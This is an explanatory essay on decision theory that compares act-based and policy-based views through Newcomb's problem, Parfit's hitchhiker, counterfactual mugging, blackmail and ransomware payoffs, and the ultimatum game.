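# Should a predictable agent refuse unfavourable deals?

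## What does a predictor know about an agent?

In decision theory, a predictable agent is one whose choices someone else can forecast and act on before the agent makes them. Such agents are common in bargaining. For example, a woman who buys used cars for a living has not raised a first offer in twenty years. She offers $8,000 for a car that is worth $9,000 to her. The dealer would accept anything above $7,500, but he would hold out for $8,400 from a stranger. Because he knows she never raises her first offer, he accepts the $8,000, and her habit saves her $400.

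One day a dealer asks her for $8,400 anyway, perhaps because he has misjudged her. If she pays, she is still $600 better off than if she walks away without a car. A buyer with years of trading ahead of her would still have an ordinary reason to refuse, because other dealers would hear that she paid and ask for more. But suppose this is the last car she will ever buy and nobody will hear what she did. She got good prices all her life because dealers expected her to refuse in exactly this situation, and decision theorists disagree about whether that gives her any reason to refuse now.

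An *act* is a single choice in a particular situation, such as paying or walking away. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face, such as "buy if the dealer takes the first offer, leave if he asks for more". A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way. The buyer's disposition may come from temperament or upbringing, and a dealer can detect it whether or not she chose it. If she doubts that she will stick to her policy, she can use *precommitment*, which means binding herself in advance to an act that she may later prefer not to perform. For example, she might leave home with $8,000 in cash and no bank card. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a negotiator can gain by visibly limiting his own options.

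On the *act-based view*, a choice is rational if it is the best act given everything the agent now knows, so the buyer facing her last dealer should pay the $8,400. On the *policy-based view*, a choice is rational if it belongs to the policy that was best as judged before the situation arose. If dealers predict her choices correctly often enough, that policy is to walk away, so she should walk away even from her last dealer. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is one formal version of the policy-based view.

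Both camps think she would have been wise to leave the card at home if she could. They disagree about what she should do when she has it with her. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a compromise. It reserves the word "rational" for the best act and treats how to bind one's future self as a separate subject, "commitment theory". Its practical advice is still to do what one would have bound oneself to do, but it drops the claim that doing so is rational, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

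### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that brought the disagreement into philosophy, and Nozick (1969) gave the first philosophical analysis of the case in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this except which forecast the predictor made.

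| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's version of the problem, the predictor's record gives the agent reason to trust it. As far as the agent knows, the predictor has never been wrong about the agent's own choices, and it has often been right about other people in the same situation, many of them similar to the agent. The calculations below assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that each additional dollar is worth the same to the agent.

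Both of the standard theories start from expected utility, an average of the values of the possible outcomes in which each value counts in proportion to its probability. They differ over which probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the question as one about how to interpret "the probability of a state S if one performs an act A". One answer is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S | A), which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. That answer leads to evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. Armendt gives the rule in the form that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965:

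V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A & Cᵢ)

Here the Cᵢ are the possible consequences of the act A, and V measures how much the agent values something. In Newcomb's problem, news that one has taken a single box makes it 99 per cent likely that the box is full:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) has a different rule, which is to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. *Causal decision theories*, an introductory article on the Alignment Forum, describes the procedure in plain words: picture the universe as it will stand at the moment of acting, change only the physical act, and run the laws of physics forward from there. As a formula:

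U(A) = Σₖ P(K) × V(A & K)

The Ks are the ways things might stand that the act cannot influence, and their probabilities therefore stay the same whichever act the agent is considering. There are two of them here, a full closed box and an empty one. Call the probability of a full box q. Then:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box for every value of q, including values very close to 0 or 1. An agent that follows CDT may be quite sure the closed box is empty because it knows it follows CDT, and it will still take both.

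Dominance reasoning gives the same verdict without any probabilities, since taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. But the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. Suppose a car owner argues that thieves will either take the car tonight or leave it, and that in either case it is less trouble not to lock the doors. The argument fails because locking the doors affects what the thieves do. In Newcomb's problem, whether the dominance argument works depends on what "independent" means. Whether the closed box contains the million is causally independent of the choice but strongly correlated with it, so a defender of CDT finds the argument sound, while a defender of EDT finds it no better than the car owner's.

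The same split arises without a mysterious being. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose the players think alike and sit in separate rooms. Cooperating has the higher expected utility if we use conditional probabilities, because a player who cooperates learns that the other probably does too. If we use causal probabilities, not cooperating is better, because neither player can affect the other's choice.

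Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one. David Lewis, who defended CDT, objected that EDT amounts to managing the news instead of the world. The usual reply is that people who take one box tend to get a million dollars.

### Where the forecast comes from

Whether anyone could really face such a choice is disputed. José Luis Bermúdez has argued that none of the real-life situations proposed so far is a true Newcomb problem. He has challenged those who disagree to describe one fully and explain convincingly how a rational person could come to hold the required conditional probabilities. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds by setting out in detail how a predictor could become accurate and what a participant should believe about that accuracy. It concludes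 that people could plausibly face a decision of this kind. The details matter because "an accurate predictor" can mean several different things, and what the predictor's accuracy reveals about the agent depends on which is meant.

The cheapest source is the agent's own track record. The car dealers have twenty years of it. A record shows which acts the agent chose in the situations that arose, and it is silent about the rest: a firm that has refused ten small ransoms has not yet shown what it would do about a ruinous one. It also hides reasons. A buyer who never went above her first offer because she never had the money looks, on paper, just like a buyer who refused on principle. (Nozick's agent relies on a record as well, but that is the predictor's record of correct forecasts. It tells the agent how far to trust the predictor and tells the predictor nothing about the agent.)

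A good judge of people can also read character from manner, speech and small hesitations. Character is the disposition behind the record, so reading it can support a forecast about a situation the agent has never met. This method is also the most open to deceit. The philosopher J. L. Mackie said in 1977 that the best character to have, if one could manage it, would be one that fooled the predictor by looking like a one-boxer, perhaps even meaning to be one, and then changing one's mind at the last minute. This might work against a mediocre judge of character. A better judge would see the change of mind coming and recognise that an agent who counts on its own last-minute freedom is still a two-boxer.

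Insurers forecast accidents from age, address and type of car, without considering character, so a careful nineteen-year-old pays the same premium as a reckless one. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might likewise test for a gene that 99.9 per cent of two-boxers carry and hardly any one-boxers do. Its forecasts would be excellent, but they would reveal only which group the agent belongs to, not how the agent reasons. If the agent had thought harder and reached the opposite conclusion, the gene and the forecast would have been the same. Many people who would take one box in the original problem would take both here, because the forecast does not depend on their reasoning in any way they can use. EDT cannot distinguish the two cases as easily, because its formula counts a correlation whatever its cause, unless the agent has other evidence about its genes that already accounts for the correlation.

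If the agent is a computer program, a predictor may be able to inspect the policy directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper on programs that learn from reward, includes a predictor of this type. The agent's policy is to one-box with some probability p. The predictor has an accuracy α, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and forecasts one-boxing with a probability that simplifies to

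p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With α = 1, the probability of a one-boxing forecast equals p, so the predictor knows the policy exactly. With α = 0.5, it equals 0.5 for every policy, so the predictor is guessing. With α = 0.9, an agent that always one-boxes is forecast to one-box nine times in ten, and an agent that never does is forecast to one-box one time in ten. If the policy is to toss a coin, even a predictor with α = 1 learns only that the agent will toss a coin, not how the coin will land. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem stipulates that if the predictor foresees that the agent will choose at random, it leaves the closed box empty.

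A predictor that has an agent's code may still not know what the agent will do, and for many programs there is no quicker way to find out than to run them. In a simulation, the predictor gives a copy of the agent the same situation and observes its choice. The predictor doesn't need to understand the agent's reasoning. If the agent had reasoned differently, the copy would have too, a connection that the gene test lacked. But a simulation shows only what the agent does in the situation the predictor ran, so that situation must match the real one. An agent that could detect the simulation could one-box there and take both boxes in reality. An agent that can't tell may itself be the copy, in which case its choice causally determines whether the million goes into the box. Even a follower of CDT then has some reason to take only one box.

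### What will happen and what would happen

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is a *straight predictor*, which means it forecasts what the agent will do in the situation that actually occurs. The agent faces one open box and one closed box whatever the forecast is. The forecast affects only the contents of the closed box, which the agent cannot see when choosing.

The car dealer, by contrast, asks himself what the buyer would do if he demanded $8,400. He concludes that she would leave, so he never demands it. Because of his forecast, the situation he considered does not occur. He is a *counterfactual predictor*, one that forecasts what an agent would do in a situation that may never occur.

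Newcomb's problem becomes a case of this sort if both boxes are made of glass. The predictor now puts in the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent, *on seeing the million*, would take that box alone. An agent with that disposition finds the box full. An agent who would take both finds it empty, and so never faces the situation the forecast was about. Because the agent can see the result of the forecast, the predictor has to specify which situation it is forecasting. Suppose the rule were only "fill the box if the agent will one-box", and the agent takes both boxes on seeing a full one but only the empty one on seeing it empty. If the predictor fills the box, the agent two-boxes, and if the predictor leaves it empty, the agent one-boxes, so no forecast comes true.

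The disagreement between the act-based and policy-based views is also sharper when the boxes are glass, because the agent is no longer uncertain about anything. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the first paper on functional decision theory (FDT, a rival to both CDT and EDT), defends the act-based view that two-boxing is rational here because it guarantees an extra $1,000. Schwarz agrees with FDT's defenders that nearly all the irrational one-boxers leave with $1 million, while most of the rational two-boxers leave with $1,000. But FDT's defenders, he says, judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent.

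Counterfactual predictors are harder to check than straight predictors. Anyone can compare a straight predictor's forecast with what the agent goes on to choose. But if the dealer never asks for $8,400 because he predicts the buyer would refuse, he never finds out whether he was right. Over a career, he may avoid making many demands that buyers would have met.

They are also more like opponents, since the dealer uses his forecast to get what he wants. Macé suggests that problems with a perfect predictor can all be read as games in which the agent moves first and the predictor sees the move and makes its best reply. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the agent as leader and the predictor as follower. On this reading of the Newcomb case, the agent chooses and the predictor then fills the box to match. This makes one-boxing look obvious, but two-boxers have a reason to distrust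 the reading because it changes the order of moves, which they think is the whole problem. The reading fits the car dealer better, since he chooses his reply to the buyer's habit for profit.

### Why the choice need not reach into the past

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's state when the predictor examines it (a brain, a character, a piece of code) leads to both the forecast and the agent's later choice, so the two tend to agree. An almanac's entry for next year's eclipse matches the eclipse for the same reason. The present positions and motions of the sun, earth and moon lead to the eclipse, and an astronomer uses them to calculate the entry. The later eclipse does not cause the earlier entry, and nothing in Newcomb's problem requires that taking one box causes the predictor to have put the million there.

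Whether the forecast comes before or after the choice matters less than it seems to. Suppose the predictor scans the agent on Monday and the agent chooses on Tuesday. On Wednesday the predictor works out its forecast from Monday's scan, without looking at what the agent did, and only then decides whether to pay out the million. The forecast is as accurate as before and the choice still does not cause it, so a follower of CDT would still take both boxes. If the predictor instead cheats by hiding a trapdoor under the closed box and dropping the million through it whenever the agent reaches for both, the act causes the loss, and followers of CDT and EDT would both take one box.

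If the agent hears about the game on Sunday, before Monday's scan, and can bind itself to one-boxing, the scan will detect that commitment. The commitment then causes the agent to get the million, by ordinary forward causation. A follower of CDT therefore has an excellent reason to precommit to one-boxing on Sunday, even though it would reject one-boxing on Tuesday if it were still free to choose.

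In deals between people, too, accepting can be bad for an agent even though being expected to accept is good, or the reverse. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives an example of each. In the first, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who is a near-perfect predictor will take him to the city only if the driver forecasts that he will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but if the driver had expected him not to pay, he would still be in the desert. In the second, a blackmailer who predicts just as well demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. Making the threat takes a little effort, and he makes it only because he forecasts that the victim will pay. Once the threat has arrived, paying $100 is better for the victim than having the secret revealed, but the blackmailer would not have made the threat if he had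 expected a refusal.

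## Should you pay when the benefit can no longer reach you?

The driver in the desert gives the traveller his reward before asking him to pay. In other deals, the agent who has to pay never gets a reward. For now, we assume that every predictor is perfect, because errors change the calculation and sometimes change whether the agent should pay.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The dying traveller comes from a milder story in *Reasons and Persons*, in which the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a great reward for taking him home, since he cannot pay until they get there. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying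 will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and he spends the night in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, raised the stakes to life and death. Being left behind is as bad for their traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver cannot make him withdraw her $1,000 from a cash machine once they reach town. If she is never wrong about what he will do, the story can end in only two ways:

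| | What the driver does | Traveller's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller would pay in town | Takes him to town | $1,000 |
| Traveller would refuse in town | Leaves him in the desert | $1,000,000 |

A traveller who reached town and kept his $1,000 would do best, but a driver who predicts perfectly never gives a lift to someone who would not pay.

The driver leaves followers of both standard theories behind, because neither would pay once in town. A follower of CDT would refuse because paying would only cause him to lose $1,000. A follower of EDT would refuse too, despite taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He can already see that he is safe, so he would learn from paying only that he is $1,000 poorer.

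*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses causal diagrams to show how a traveller must reason to end up paying. He must choose a rule for deciding rather than a single act, because the driver's forecast depends on his rule. He must also ignore the fact that he is already in town when he compares rules. If he takes his rescue for granted, the rule "refuse" looks as safe as the rule "pay" and saves him $1,000. An agent who follows UDT meets both requirements, so the driver gives him a lift.

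An honest man who has never heard of decision theory would also be rescued, because the driver does not care why he would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that moral feelings such as honesty affect people's judgements about the case. In money terms, the traveller's problem is the same as the one with glass boxes: the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 if and only if it would afterwards give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because death stands out in one story and the spare $1,000 in the other, or because cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so easily swayed by how a case is described deserve little trust. That conclusion supports their case for taking one glass box, but it also weakens the intuition that the traveller should pay, which may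 rest partly on gratitude that the payoffs leave out.

A man dying in the desert who promises a driver $1,000 probably means it, but his intention helps him only if it will last until they reach town, because the driver predicts what he will do there. If he would reconsider at the cash machine and walk away, she will leave him behind. Parfit considers the reply that the man could decide in the desert to keep his promise, since that decision would be better for him. Parfit answers that the man knows he never does what will be worse for him, and knows that paying will be worse. The man therefore knows he will not pay, and he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. If he can decide to pay, he is not the purely self-interested man in the story. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty about forming an intention for the sake of a reward.

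A binding contract would solve the problem, and followers of CDT and EDT would both sign one in the desert if they could. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that contracts usually cost something to arrange, while a traveller who would pay of his own accord gets the lift without one. He compares the driver's forecast to a reputation. People who cheat usually earn a bad reputation and suffer for it in later deals, but the traveller loses the driver's trust in the same deal, because she can see that he plans to cheat in town.

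*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) makes a similar case for keeping a contract that two parties will make only once. If others know that an agent breaks contracts, they will not sign one with it. The argument depends on the agent practising "resolute choice", which means adopting a plan and carrying it out without reconsidering it at each step. Resolute choice can rule out strong forms of exploitation, but making full compliance more rational than partial compliance may still require institutions. For example, if the driver asks for $1,000 but would make the trip for $600, she would rescue a traveller who is firmly resolved to hand over only $600.

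None of this settles whether the traveller is rational to pay once he is in town. Parfit discusses a self-interest theory on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. On that theory, a traveller who can make himself trustworthy should do so, because his life will go better, but paying the driver is still irrational. Parfit does not think the theory contradicts itself, because the aim it gives the traveller is that his life go as well as possible, and being rational is not a further aim. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They think a theory is unlikely to be the correct account of rational choice if it implies that people should stop using it as soon as possible.

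A traveller who follows FDT pays because he reasons that if he were going to refuse, he would still be in the desert. This sounds as if his choice in town could change what the driver did hours ago. Topper replies that CDT also requires the traveller to imagine something that cannot happen. He has to suppose that he refuses while the driver's forecast stays the same, even though the driver based it on the reasoning that leads to the traveller's choice.

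### Counterfactual mugging

The traveller who pays has at least been rescued. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a deal in which the agent who pays gets nothing. A perfect and completely honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent hears about the deal only after the coin has landed tails. (Some accounts swap the two sides of the coin. Here the agent always pays on tails.)

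The agent can work out what each policy was worth before the toss:

Value of paying on tails = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Value of refusing on tails = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Now that the coin has landed tails, the values are different:

Value of paying = −$100

Value of refusing = $0

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, because paying can no longer cause anything good and isn't evidence of anything good either. Followers of UDT pay, because they decide using the probabilities they had before the toss.

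Nesov rules out the easier reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it gains nothing from a reputation as someone who pays. The coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it landed tails in nearly all of them, and almost no other version of the agent collected $10,000. With advance warning, the agent could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused Omega, which would have made paying $100 the cheaper option on tails. But it had no warning, and the dispute is mainly about whether a commitment it never made can still give it a reason to pay.

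Nesov's readers tried to make paying seem more natural. One asked the agent to imagine that Omega was about to tell it that it would have received $10,000 had Omega not predicted a refusal. An agent in that position would certainly wish it were the kind that pays. But this only explains why an agent should want to be that kind before it knows how the coin landed, because an agent that has seen tails knows it will never have that conversation.

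Another reader offered an everyday version. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, which cost $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you, and it loses. Should you give him his $100 back? Some readers thought so, and one asked whether they would give Omega the same answer. Others replied that you and Bob have a friendship to maintain and may want to do each other favours again. Bob also spent his own money on your behalf, whereas Omega bought nothing. And in the story, Bob's willingness to hand over any winnings didn't depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. You might well owe Bob $100 for these ordinary reasons without owing Omega anything.

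A third reader invented a rival predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent that has met neither predictor expects to meet No-mega with probability r and Omega with probability 1 − r. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − r) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth r × $10,000, so paying is better only if r is below about 0.33. The example shows that the $4,950 depends on what the agent expected before Omega arrived, including which predictors it thought it might meet. It does not show that the agent should refuse, because nothing in Nesov's story suggests that No-mega exists.

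The same problem can arise without Omega, which can seem too contrived to matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a version with two people. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob has his own penalty for inaccuracy, which makes it best for him to state what he believes. He cannot see Alice's face, but he is very good at working out how she thinks.

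Suppose high and low cards are equally likely and Alice draws a low one. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she is someone who never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. But if Alice would show a low card, Bob can infer that a card she hides is high, so she would lose a dollar whenever she drew a high one. Showing low cards would therefore cost her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card would cost 25 cents.

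When Alice holds a low card, she is in the same position as an agent that has seen tails. Keeping quiet costs her 25 cents, and it would have saved her money only if she had drawn a high card. People who refuse to comment even when the truth would do them no harm follow a similar policy. They usually have an ordinary reason to stay consistent, because they expect more questions, but Alice plays only once.

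### Who gets the benefit

An agent could consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the researcher Abram Demski distinguishes "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" cases. In all-upside cases, such as the traveller's problem, an agent that chooses by its earlier beliefs, as UDT recommends, does better in the situation it is actually in. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes exist.

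The two cases differ most clearly when prediction is perfect. Everyone who arrives in town with the driver pays her, so there are no refusers there who did better. Some agents do refuse Omega after the coin lands tails, however, and they end up $100 richer than those who pay. The payers do better only if we also count what they would have received on heads.

That makes the case for paying Omega depend on probabilities, whereas a traveller facing a perfect driver only needs to prefer losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000. If the coin's probability of landing tails were above 100/101, or about 99 per cent, paying would have been a bad policy even before the toss. Two agents with different beliefs about the coin could therefore disagree about whether to pay, and seeing it land tails would not settle which of them had been right.

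Relying on the old probabilities can also become expensive. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Omega comes back a week after the agent has paid and asks for money again, based on the same coin toss. The agent still uses its beliefs from before the toss, when heads and tails were equally likely, so it pays again for the same reason. If Omega comes back every week for a year, the agent will have paid $5,200 over a coin it knew had landed tails.

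Demski says a decision theory can handle all-upside cases in the updateless way without handling mixed-upside cases that way. So an agent that pays the driver isn't thereby committed to paying Omega, and a defender of paying Omega needs a separate argument.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Two contributors to the online forum LessWrong independently proposed a variant that might supply one. Omega again tosses a fair coin and tells the agent how it landed, but now it asks for $100 either way. On heads, it then gives the agent $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on tails. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent has four possible policies:

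| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays loses $100 and receives $10,000, so it gains $9,900 whichever way the coin falls, while one that always refuses gains nothing.

The agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails are like the two players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where paying means cooperating. But only one of them ever exists, because the coin lands only one way.

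The usual reason for refusing in the original case is that the coin landed tails, so what would have happened on heads does not matter. An agent that applies this principle to the new deal will refuse on heads, because it takes the forecast about tails as fixed, and will refuse on tails for the same reason. It gets nothing however the coin lands, while an agent that judges whole policies gets $9,900 either way, so the refuser cannot object that the payer's gain exists only in a world that never happened. Those who favour paying argue that if the principle fails here, agents should choose between policies, and with a fair coin the best policy in the original case is to pay. It would look arbitrary to care about unrealised outcomes in one deal and ignore them in the other.

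The objection is that an agent can pay in the new deal without caring about unrealised outcomes. Suppose it sees heads and believes that it would reason in the same way on tails. Its decision to pay is then evidence that Omega has forecast payment on tails and will give it $10,000 in the real world, much as taking one box is evidence that the box is full. An EDT agent with this belief would pay, but it would still refuse in the original case, where paying is evidence only that it will have $100 less. This combination isn't arbitrary, because in both deals the agent considers only what it can expect to receive, given what it knows.

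Defenders of the argument can try to weaken the link between the two choices, for example by having Omega ask for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. An agent that pays $100 might not have paid $200, so paying on heads is weaker evidence about the forecast. If the link becomes weak enough, a follower of EDT will stop paying. An agent that chooses a whole policy still pays either way and ends with $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails.

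The argument from the symmetrical deal gives a good reason to judge policies as wholes when the chosen policy beats refusing whichever way the coin falls. The original deal needs a further argument, because the policy of paying leaves the agent $100 worse off on tails in exchange for a gain on heads. An agent that has already seen tails could accept the argument from the symmetrical deal and still ask why it should make that exchange now.

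## Should you refuse threats and bad offers made because you are expected to accept?

The traveller in the desert and the agent who meets Omega both gain if the predictor expects them to pay. A blackmailer's victim loses by being expected to pay, because the blackmailer only threatens people he expects to pay. On the policy-based view, an agent should therefore pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, because the agent benefits from being expected to do so. But refusing is hard to defend once the blackmailer has made a demand despite the agent's policy of refusing.

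### Blackmail and ransomware

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she asks for money and he refuses, he exposes her as a blackmailer and his indiscretion becomes public, which hurts them both. So she blackmails him only if she expects him to pay.

Ransomware has the same structure. A gang breaks into a firm's computers, encrypts the data and offers to sell the firm the key. Suppose the attack costs the gang $10,000 in effort and risk, the ransom is $100,000, and losing the data would cost the firm $1,000,000. Before it attacks, the gang studies the firm and predicts whether it would pay.

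| | Gang attacks | Gang stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm would pay | Firm loses $100,000, gang gains $90,000 | No gain or loss |
| Firm would refuse | Firm loses $1,000,000, gang loses $10,000 | No gain or loss |

Once the gang has encrypted the data, the firm must choose between losing $100,000 and losing $1,000,000. A follower of CDT pays, because paying causes the gang to hand over the key (assuming the gang keeps its word). A follower of EDT also pays, because the attack has already happened and refusing would only be evidence of a bigger loss. A gang that can foresee this makes $90,000 from each such firm.

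The gang would gain nothing by spending $10,000 to attack a firm that would refuse to pay, so it looks for another victim. Before any attack, the firm can expect to lose $100,000 if its policy is to pay and nothing if its policy is to refuse, provided the gang always predicts correctly. Followers of UDT and FDT therefore refuse. If the gang sometimes attacks a refuser by mistake, the firm loses $900,000 more each time than it would by paying, so refusing is the better policy only if such mistakes are rare enough.

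This argument depends on the gang losing money when a firm refuses. If the gang could sell a refuser's data to a competitor for $30,000, it would make a $20,000 profit even from a firm that never paid, so it would attack whether or not it expected the firm to pay. Refusing would then not prevent attacks, and on both views the firm should pay.

The firm also does not have to refuse every time. If the gang thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of payment, it expects to receive $10,000, which just covers its costs. A firm with a 9 per cent chance of paying is therefore still a bad target. If a gang attacks by mistake, the firm at least has a small chance of getting its data back for $100,000.

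Schwarz calls the advice to refuse insane. Suppose a blackmailer wants a single $1 payment to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who would pay, but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse can receive the demand. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. It would have been better if nobody had blackmailed you, but you can no longer choose that. He admits that this is not much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares would call paying irrational and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

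The case is also unusual because the demand is only $1. A policy of refusing saves you $1 and risks ruin, so even judged in advance it is a good policy only if the blackmailer hardly ever threatens a refuser by mistake. Someone who holds the policy-based view could pay the $1 because such mistakes are too common, and still refuse a demand for $100,000.

The two sides also measure success differently. People who pay do better among those who have received a demand, but people who would refuse may do better among everyone with secrets, because fewer of them receive demands. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this advantage when it comes from the agent's own disposition, but he points out that it depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish followers of FDT by giving them only bad options.

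A follower of CDT can foresee all this before any blackmailer turns up, and would adopt a policy of refusing. The philosopher Pruss (2015) explains that this may not help, because once the demand arrives, the agent does better by dropping the policy, so it is open to blackmail again. He explores a model in which making a commitment changes the agent's utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. If the agent values keeping its word enough, it no longer gains by dropping the policy.

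Schwarz has a similar solution. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than submit, refusing is his best act by ordinary causal reasoning. People rarely blackmail a follower of CDT with "a vengeful streak", so such an agent gets the benefit claimed for FDT. But this solution works by changing what the agent wants. A manager who values defying the gang at more than $900,000 loses nothing by his own standards when he refuses to pay. Schwarz still advises a manager who cares only about money to pay, though he accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

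### The ultimatum game

An agent that accepts too readily can also lose when nobody has threatened it. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects, neither gets anything.

A responder who cares only about money and will never meet the proposer again should accept even $1, because the alternative is nothing. The standard prediction for self-interested players is therefore that the proposer, knowing this, offers as little as possible and the responder accepts. But the proposer, like the car dealer, is a counterfactual predictor, and will offer $5 if they expect the responder to reject anything less.

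Real responders often turn money down. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, compares two groups of players, one of them Kenyan farmers. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, and almost half of the farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent. A proposer who offers the farmers 30 per cent therefore keeps the other 70 per cent only a little more than half the time, an average of slightly over 35 per cent. If the farmers always accepted an equal split, he would do better to offer one and keep 50 per cent.

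The farmers may not have been following a policy at all. CORE Econ mentions reciprocity, social norms and a dislike of inequality as possible influences. If people reject low offers out of a general concern for fairness, they should also treat others well when they have the chance. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* tested this by having people play three other games, in which they could share money, trust someone or cooperate. It found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and prosocial behaviour in those games. People who reject low offers may therefore be protecting themselves rather than standing up for fairness, although the missing correlation doesn't prove it.

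### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A responder who always rejects less than $5 does badly when the proposer has a slightly different idea of what is fair. If the proposer honestly believes that $4.50 is fair, the two of them lose the whole $10 over a difference of 50 cents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed FDT with Soares, has a milder rule, which appears in one of his novels. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If $5 is the fair share and the proposer offers x dollars, the proposer keeps 10 − x, so the responder accepts with a probability just under

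5 / (10 − x)

If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, or about 83 per cent. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would average $5, the same as from a fair offer. At 82 per cent he averages $4.92, so the greedy offer costs him 8 cents on average.

| Offer | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Limit on the chance of acceptance | Responder's average at the limit |
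|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

A responder who follows the rule accepts an offer of $4.50 about 91 per cent of the time, so small disagreements about fairness now prevent far fewer deals.

The rule still leaves a conflict between act and policy. A responder offered $4 rolls a die, and about one time in six the rule requires him to reject the offer. When that happens, he would do better to ignore the die and take the money. But if the proposer expects him to do that, the rule no longer discourages greedy offers. The proposer must expect the responder to obey the die, but doesn't need to predict how it will land.

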